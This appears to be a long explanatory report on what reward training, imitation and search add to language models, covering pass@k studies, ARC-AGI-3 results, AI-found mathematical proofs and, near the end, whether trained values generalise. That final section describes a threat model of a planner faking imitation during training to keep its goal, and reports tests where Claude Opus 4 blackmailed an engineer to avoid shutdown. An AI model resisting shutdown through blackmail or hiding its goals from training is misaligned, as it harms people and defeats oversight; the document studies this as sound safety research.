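A model that is right on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of being right at least once in 256 attempts.

Reward training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time on each of two problems, and after reward training it is right 90% of the time on one and never on the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

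In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reward-trained models with their *base models*, the models before reward training, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its reward-trained version.

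Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. For the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they found at least one valid solution in five of six clear cases. That is a small sample, but the programming results also suggest that luck doesn't fully explain the base model's correct answers, because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

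They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the reward-trained model's solutions, and found that these were among the solutions the base model was most likely to generate. They checked only two problems and left open whether much longer reward training would give a different result.

Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning did extend what a model could solve. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. This reverses the roles in Sutton's argument, since examples added new abilities while reward made existing ones more reliable. But DeepSeek-R1, which produced the examples, had itself learned by reinforcement learning.

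#### The few choices that reward changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small base model with its reward-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model was right 10.0% of the time and the reward-trained one 19.3%. The researchers then ran the two together, taking each token from the base model unless the models' most probable next tokens differed, in which case they used the reward-trained model's choice.

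The combination achieved 90.5% of the improvement, reaching 18.4% accuracy, although the reward-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model.

The base model could therefore carry out most of the steps but went wrong at particular decisions. Those decisions may still have been difficult, since a weak chess player would also improve with a strong player's advice on one move in 25. The average response was about 6,200 tokens long, so 4% means about 250 interventions.

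Zhang and colleagues tested whether the base model could match the reward-trained model if sampling favored its most probable responses more strongly. They sampled in proportion to the fourth power of each response's probability, so that a response twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. This helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. Reward training must therefore do more than amplify differences in the base model's probabilities. It adds information about which available choices lead to correct answers, which is the contribution Sutton attributes to evaluation.

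#### Problems that the base model never solves

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where the base model fails however many attempts it gets. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, a model had to find paths through pictures of mazes. The base model solved no maze with a path of five or more steps, even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training on paths of up to five steps and two turns, it solved some mazes with six or seven steps, but none with eight or more.

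The base model's score of zero is suspiciously low. A program that wrote five random moves would match a given five-step path once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts on average, so with 1,024 attempts per maze it would solve about 63% of such mazes. A base model that does worse than this has some systematic fault, perhaps in reading the picture. Reward training clearly gave the model an ability it had lacked, but repairing such a fault is less impressive than discovering a new way to plan.

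The model also earned partial credit for each correct step at the start of its path. The researchers could compute this credit only because they had the solution. It allowed training to start where the model had no complete successes, but it made the reward resemble the targets given in supervised learning.

Scale seems to matter too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a model with a trillion weights was trained with reward, its pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept improving. On this evidence, reward training first widens the range of problems a model can solve and then makes it more reliable within that range. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion: reward improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may bring out new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. Tong and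 colleagues' reward-trained route models never outperformed the best supervised one, but they were trained only on routes well within that limit.

None of these designs can settle what counts as a new ability. A model that samples from all its tokens gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. A high pass@k shows that the model can find a solution within k attempts, and a pass@k of zero shows only that it did not find one in that many. In practice, whether a model succeeds once in a million attempts or once in two can decide whether a problem gets solved.

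The simplest form of search is to generate many answers and test each one. A base model's rare correct answers are useful only if a test can pick them out. Reward training in effect does some of this testing during training instead of during use. More elaborate search lets a model build on partial results, and the section "Results on new puzzles and open mathematical problems" reports how much a harness changed scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

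### Byrnes on imitating a learner

A model's weights usually stay fixed once people start using it, regardless of how it was trained. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems don't naturally have it. In March 2026 the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating something that has it.

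The example is a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning program that learned to play Atari video games. It starts with random weights and improves at *Breakout* over a million rounds of updates. A transformer is trained on this whole process to predict the next move. The transformer then plays with its weights frozen, always choosing the move it predicts is most likely.

The transformer may well learn to play as the Q-network played at some stage of its training. But the Q-network progressed by changing its weights, and the transformer's weights are now fixed. To imitate the learning, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million updates using only the temporary values it computes from its input.

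Byrnes compares the transformer with an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method no real computer can run, which considers every possible program and favours short ones.

| | Ideal imitator | Transformer trained to predict the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Rules it can learn | Every computable algorithm | One forward pass through the transformer, with any possible weights |
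| What it has to imitate | The Q-network, including its weight updates | The same |
| Result with unlimited data | The Q-network itself | Whichever forward pass comes closest to the Q-network |

Unlike the ideal imitator, the transformer can't copy the learning perfectly, because the algorithm it would need is not one of the rules available to it. More data won't change that, and Byrnes doesn't think 10,000 forward passes with a chain of thought would either. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of updates is to run the updates, and a system that runs them is no longer imitating.

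So a language model can write like a person today, or like the same person after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to someone spending years creating a new field. Byrnes also expects that if a model were given a huge textbook on a science unlike anything in its training data, it could not understand, criticise and develop that science from the prompt alone.

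The argument weakens Fleuret's reply to Sutton, that a perfect imitator of original thinkers would have to imitate how they reach new ideas. A model might imitate an afternoon of reasoning, but if an idea takes ten years in which the thinker's brain changes, a model with frozen weights would need to fit those changes into its context.

Byrnes says this argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid or could never develop into superintelligence. He says it is also compatible with a system that collects new data and keeps training on them, because the learning then comes from the training code. He leaves open how much today's models still depend on imitation after reward training.

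### Learning from context, notes and new weights

The most direct challenge to Byrnes is *algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues published in 2022. They recorded the complete training histories of reinforcement learning programs, from poor play to good play, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from the long history before it. On new tasks, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next with its weights frozen, and it needed fewer attempts than the programs it had imitated.

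So a frozen imitator can copy some learning, but the new tasks were similar to the old ones. In one set of tasks, an agent has to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid, and only the goal's position changes. Identifying one square out of 81 takes 6.3 bits of information. A transformer could do this with a rule such as "search the room, then return to where the reward was", without reproducing the algorithm that generated the histories. Byrnes is reluctant to take the result at face value. It refutes the broadest claim, that imitation can never produce a system that improves with experience, but it is little evidence that imitation can reproduce what an algorithm learns over a million updates.

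Language models also learn from their prompts. A model can often play an invented game as soon as someone explains the rules. Byrnes accepts that such *in-context learning* can imitate a small number of weight updates, so the disagreement is about how far it extends.

External memory extends a model's learning further. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that after each task a model should write short notes that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up. If the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, ten tasks a day with 1,000 tokens of notes each would fill the other half in 50 days. The essay suggests that by then a newer model could take over the notes and compress them.

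This may be enough for most jobs, where the difficulty is knowing a company's habits and past mistakes. But the essay distinguishes having the right information from getting better at using it, and predicts real gains in intelligence only from the next generation of models. This resembles Byrnes's distinction between keeping track of information and building new knowledge. A model with fixed weights can note that a method failed, but it doesn't get better at using its notes.

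The remaining option is to change the weights. The main obstacle, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites what a model knew before. Developers can mix old data with the new, or use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer has a table W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, LoRA replaces it with

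W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. This works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its weights during use whenever it encounters surprising input. Another Google proposal, Nested Learning, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. As of early 2026, researchers had tested it only on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models were probably just forgetting "a little bit less".

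These methods don't contradict Byrnes, because they change the weights. They do show that the obstacle is frozen weights rather than the supervised loss, since a system that keeps training to predict the next token of new text is still a supervised learner. Such a system would need good new text, though. Lin and colleagues could discard wrong solutions before fine-tuning because a program could check them. A system developing a new science would have to choose which of its own ideas to learn from, often without such a program.

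## Results on new puzzles and open mathematical problems

A player can test ideas in a game without an expert to judge them, because every move has a visible result. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games with no stated rules or goal. Models play with fixed weights, so whatever they learn about a game has to fit in their context or notes.

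### Chollet's case for unfamiliar games

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the foundation, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, high skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving the system enough practice or data. Chollet's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, therefore used a different hidden rule for every puzzle. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

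*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the games, explains how developers can bring a model's training data close to the secret test puzzles even if nobody has leaked them. A model can generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation suspects that this has happened, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't name the test or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

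For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation set up its own game studio. The games rely on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid words, numbers and conventions like green for "go". Only 25 of the games are public, and the 110 private ones are deliberately harder and different. To keep the games novel, the designers regarded two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

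### A bucket, some paint and a target

Each game shows a board of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and the board changes only when the player acts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

In the game cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner, and the player has to discover both the controls and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models played the game. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotates the bucket by its fourth move and observed what the paint key did by its sixth. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket and then dip it, and it scored 0%. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation, or for Flood-It, a puzzle about filling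 areas with colour.

Both models often misidentified new games as existing ones. In ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to transform it until it matches another object (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025). GPT-5.5 identified this game as *Breakout*. These errors are failures of inductive bias, since a few moves are consistent with many possible games and the models favored games from their training data.

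A model could also win a level with a wrong theory of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves using the theory that a click teleported its character. The first level did not expose the error. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

### How the score works

The foundation measures efficiency by counting moves. If a typical successful human tester needs h moves for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

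(h / a)²,

with a cap for levels where the model is much faster than people. A model that needs 20 moves where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that finishes only the first three at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

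Counting moves also leaves out most of the computation used in playing. If a model works through hundreds of possibilities in its chain of thought before pressing a key, only the keypress counts. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much experience a player needs, but Chollet's idea of efficiency could just as well cover computing power or the data a player had before it started.

### From below 1% to 100%

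At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The table gives official scores from then until December. The last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's end-of-year results.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
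| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Brute force doesn't explain the high scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By contrast, the winning entry in a 2025 preview of the test, a small network that learned which actions changed the screen, made about 256,000 moves to complete 18 levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, and it now accepts that this was wrong.

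People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What the harness changed

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record can hold about 42 boards, and some games run for hundreds of moves.

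OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

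This comparison is fair because the model and the games stayed the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a comparison between this 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is less fair because official scores like the 30.2% come from the harder private games.

The foundation now publishes results for both arrangements. Its provider adapter keeps GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The scores at different reasoning settings are revealing:

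| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the results with the adapter but affects them a great deal with the standard harness, probably because the model then has to reconstruct so much at every move. Oddly, the model does better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps. The first row also suggests that compaction contributes a lot, since a model that does no private reasoning has little to preserve.

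#### Model or surroundings

The adapter contains no hints about the games and no tools for solving them. It mainly lets the model remember in the way OpenAI trained it to. Without it, the model is a bit like a chess player whose memory is wiped after every move and who has only a notebook. The standard harness therefore measures how well a model chooses what to write down, but a low score there is weak evidence that the model can't learn a new game. The higher score, achieved with the adapter, is better evidence of whether it can.

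Chollet makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder, he rejects harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

Other harnesses add more than memory, such as one from researchers at Duke University that lets a model run code to search its past moves. In one variant of a game, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation had let the harness builders see only a few of the public games, and their designs worked much better on those than on the rest. A harness can therefore contain its designers' knowledge of particular games without making the model better at new ones.

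*PRO-LONG* (2026) shows that general help for an agent can be very simple. It gives a coding agent the complete log of a game and lets it search that log with code. This added 18 percentage points to the agent's score, while tools for writing notes added little. When GPT-6 Astra played in this harness, it wrote its own software for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened. This comes close to Sutton's variation, evaluation and selective retention, with the game providing the evaluation and the files serving as memory.

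Claims about the public games need more caution. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games. But the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. The 30% also appears to be Opus 5's official score, so the comparison probably mixes two sets of games.

Smaller models can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a single graphics processor, using a compressed open model that started with 176 billion weights. The agent tries short series of moves and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files. Its best score on the competition's public leaderboard was 75.56%. Its weights don't change in response to the test games, so it stores everything it learns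 about a game in its context and files. This illustrates how much an agent can learn by keeping notes, without the weight updates that Byrnes considers necessary for building new knowledge, although learning a game in a few hundred moves is a much smaller task than creating a science.

Scores on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months, which better memory settings can't explain. The models improved, but it is unclear how far the games still were from their training data. OpenAI's crawler collected web pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, two months after the public games appeared. A developer could also have trained a model on thousands of artificial games of the same general type, and outsiders can't check. A model trained this way would still have to discover the rules of a private game, but the training could give it practice at discovering rules in this format.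 The games would then be less novel to it than the test's designers intended.

### Open problems in mathematics

Even a completely new game has a solution its designers know, so the foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Open problems in mathematics already come close to such a test, because their answers are not in any training data, unless someone published one unnoticed, and a proof is either correct or not.

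Success in one of these tests doesn't guarantee success in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the games, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture says that if no single line is the only link between two parts of a network, one can always choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. A cube is an easy case, because the outlines of its six faces use each edge twice.

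Three results from the autumn of 2026 involved very different amounts of search, as far as their developers have described it.

#### 722 manuscripts, mostly from single prompts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. In November, the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checkable proofs, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for such proofs.

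The model's success rate on open problems was 9%, so it must have been choosing promising approaches itself rather than relying on an evaluator to pick out rare lucky ones. It may still have searched, even with a single prompt, because a reasoning model can try and abandon many approaches within one chain of thought, and it had presumably learned to do this through reward.

#### Navier–Stokes and about 10,000 agents

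The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In their usual form they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force. Friction smooths out differences in speed, but the term (u · ∇)u can amplify them. A famous question, with a million-dollar prize, is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this "blowing up".

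On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of computing by a single agent if they all worked the whole time.

A much simpler equation shows why the force has to be smooth. Let v be a speed that feeds on itself:

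dv/dt = v² + f.

In the simplified equation dv/dt = v² + f, anyone can pick a speed v that becomes infinite and calculate the force f it needs. For v = 2/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, dv/dt is 2/(1 − t)² and v² is 4/(1 − t)², so f = −2/(1 − t)². This force becomes infinite too, so the example doesn't help. For v = 1/(1 − t), dv/dt and v² are both 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and the speed becomes infinite without any force. A proof that this happens in the real equations with a smooth force needs a similar cancellation at every point of a three-dimensional flow, with pressure and friction included.

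Whether the agents came up with the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen this work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup without any outside force, written with a great deal of help from AI.

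If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that came from elsewhere. That would still be impressive mathematics, but poor evidence that they can find a new method. If OpenAI is right, two groups arrived at similar ideas independently, which would suggest that the existing literature already pointed toward those ideas. Either way, the agents' proof was new, and the dispute is only about how original its underlying idea was.

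#### Five pages on invariant subspaces

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with its model Claude as the author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), a Spanish mathematics blog, explains the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

Rotating a globe moves most of its points but leaves the axis in place. The axis is an *invariant subspace* of the rotation, which means that the rotation takes every vector on the axis to a vector on the axis. The plane through the equator is another invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Vectors in such a space are infinite lists of numbers that still have lengths and angles. A bounded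 linear operator is a rule for transforming these vectors that respects addition and scaling and never stretches a vector by more than a fixed factor.

Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator T that has none. For this, T has to meet a severe condition. Take any vector x except zero, apply T again and again, and form weighted sums of the results:

x, Tx, T²x, T³x, …

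These sums have to come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. Otherwise, the vectors they can approach would form an invariant subspace.

Some starting vectors meet this condition easily, but a counterexample has to meet it for every starting vector. Let T shift a list one place to the right, so that (a, b, c, …) becomes (0, a, b, …). Starting from (1, 0, 0, …), the sums can approach any list. But starting from (0, 1, 0, …), the sums always have 0 in first place. The lists that begin with 0 therefore form an invariant subspace, so the shift is not a counterexample.

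The general strategy was not new. Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s, though on spaces that lack the geometry of a Hilbert space. Mathematicians therefore knew what a counterexample would have to do, but for decades they had been unable to build one for Hilbert spaces. In Boden's terms, this is probably exploratory creativity.

An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. The paper is five pages long, so a specialist can read it in an afternoon, which makes the result easier to learn from. We can't tell from its length how much search came before it, because a short proof can come after many failed attempts.

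### Solving a problem and understanding it

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They regard solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

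OpenAI's 722 manuscripts illustrate the objection. If a mathematician needed one week to understand each, the whole collection would take about 14 years. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not which ideas in its proof are worth using again. Famous problems have often been valuable because people had to develop new theories to solve them, and a solution that nobody studies doesn't provide this benefit.

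However, this is an argument about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't make the proofs less new or less correct. It also doesn't depend much on who found them, because a human proof that nobody could follow would have the same fault. The statement emphasizes human understanding and leaves open whether the models understand their proofs.

### Imitation, reward and search

These results show that AI systems can produce work that is both new and good, contrary to a popular claim. The problems were open, so the solutions were new to everyone, and the proofs are correct. One model made progress on hundreds of problems, which makes luck an implausible explanation. The private games add evidence that such systems can work out unfamiliar rules from a few moves.

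These results don't refute Sutton's own position, because he exempts systems that have a way to check their output. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with reward, the games respond to every move, and a computer can check a formal proof. Someone who agreed with Sutton in January 2026 could have predicted that mathematics would be among the first sciences such systems mastered.

The results also don't settle whether supervised learning alone would have been enough. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that it would not. It reports that in March 2026 the latest language models still did poorly on the old grid puzzles if they answered without a chain of thought or other adaptation during the test. But this evidence doesn't separate the effect of adapting during the test from the effect of training with rewards, since a model can also learn to write out its reasoning from examples, without receiving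 a reward.

A direct test would give the same 4,000 problems to a model before its reward training. If it solved some of them in one attempt each, imitation would be enough for new mathematics. If it needed a million attempts and a proof checker, the success would be due largely to the search. If it solved none even with both, reward training would have added something essential, at least within that number of attempts. The pretraining data would also have to exclude text from reward-trained models.

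Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject. The foundation argues that current reasoning models do well where their training covers the field thoroughly and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics has an enormous literature and formal proofs. A new theory in history or psychology can't be checked this way, so a 9% success rate on open mathematical problems is weak evidence of how often a model's ideas would be good in those fields.

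## Whether trained values carry over to new situations

No program can check a model's values the way a proof checker checks a theorem. Developers teach good behaviour partly by fine-tuning models on examples of it, but examples don't determine what a learner does in other situations, as in Marcus's case of the four even numbers. A model that has learned to answer ordinary questions honestly may or may not stay honest when a lie would keep it from being shut down.

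### Cohen and Hutter on imitating people

If a supervised learner can only imitate, as Sutton argues, that may be good news for safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a highly advanced supervised learner trained to imitate people. They argue that it would probably not cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
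2. Very few people who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

The argument concerns extinction only. People also lie, steal and blackmail, so a perfect imitator would sometimes do these things too.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Suppose an imitator departs from human behaviour in one situation out of a million. This would hardly change its average loss, but a system that handles ten million situations a day would depart from human behaviour about ten times a day. Nearly all of these departures would presumably be harmless blunders, because taking over the world requires a long series of skilful actions. They threaten the argument only if they are systematic.

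Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how this could happen in a reinforcement learner, and Cohen and Hutter adapt the idea to imitation before responding to it. Two networks could fit every training example equally well but work differently inside. One works out what a person would do and does that. The other contains a planner with its own goal, which copies people during training so that the updates don't change its goal, then pursues that goal after release.

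Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would need the unlikely beliefs that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its outputs change its weights now and the world later. Predicting people doesn't require these beliefs, since nothing that happens after a prediction affects its accuracy. This reply seems weaker for language models, because their training text describes how developers train and release them. But knowing such facts is different from using them to plan, and Cohen and Hutter deny only that a planner would come to see its own outputs as actions in the outside world.

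Their other reply is that gradient descent should gradually repurpose the planner's weights for something more useful. During training, the planner only has to approve whatever the imitating part of the network proposes. A constant "yes" would give the same predictions, so nothing in training preserves the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

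Even if both replies succeed, the argument doesn't cover today's leading models, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learners that plan over long periods an extinction risk, since their training makes them as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. They want regulators to treat these systems differently from supervised learners.

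### Acting where there is nobody to imitate

Steven Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that good behaviour would last in a system that keeps learning. He considers a system that updates its weights as it develops a new science. It can keep learning facts through prediction, because every surprising observation corrects its expectations. But Byrnes thinks that learning to predict does not constrain which actions the system chooses in a new domain. For example, a system that learned to predict which new molecules are poisonous could use that knowledge equally well to avoid them or to make them.

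The system could copy what people do in a familiar field, but there is no human behaviour to copy in a field that nobody has entered. Byrnes therefore expects the system to learn how to act there from the results of its actions, which would make it more like the reinforcement learners that worry Cohen and Hutter.

People usually keep their values when they enter a new field, and developers could try to achieve the same in an AI system by mixing in training on good character as it learns. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long. Character training relies on patterns in human writing, where a promise to be honest usually comes before something honest. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model to be "honest" would teach it to lie. As the weights move further from their state after pretraining, there is less reason to expect such patterns to hold.

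A separate judge with fixed weights would avoid the drift, but Byrnes expects strong optimisation against it to find outputs that fool it, and weak optimisation to fall behind. All this is speculation about a kind of system that nobody has built and that Byrnes thinks may be impossible. However, researchers can test one of its assumptions on existing models, namely that their good behaviour depends heavily on what they learned in pretraining.

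### Teaching a model not to blackmail

Anthropic has run the most detailed experiments on whether trained values carry over to new situations. In its 2025 tests, a model works on its own with access to email and other tools, and finds that it could protect its goal or its existence by doing something unethical. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

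Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer account also called *Teaching Claude Why*, blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. They think that in a situation unlike those chats, the model fell back on pretraining and continued the text as a dramatic story about an AI. One finding that supports this is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

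The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. The table shows how often the resulting models acted unethically, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
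| Dilemmas like the test, with good choices and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprising because all of its roughly 10,000 examples showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues produced the answers for the next row by instructing Claude to think carefully about ethics, then deleted the instruction before training. The choices in these answers were as good as those in the second row, but Claude also explained them.

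In the last set, the user faces the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and they ask the assistant what to do. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, so the advice format alone helped very little.

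Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test could nearly eliminate unethical choices on the test, but it didn't improve the audit results. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of the models they compared. Two sets of training examples can therefore produce almost the same test score but different behaviour elsewhere, and a developer who looked only at the test couldn't tell whether behaviour had also improved elsewhere.

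A commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

#### Documents and stories

In another method, Kutasov and colleagues trained models to predict the next token of documents about the constitution and of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, all written by language models. The method used no sample conversations of the desired behaviour, and the stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. Many stories described ordinary difficult conversations and how the character set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism.

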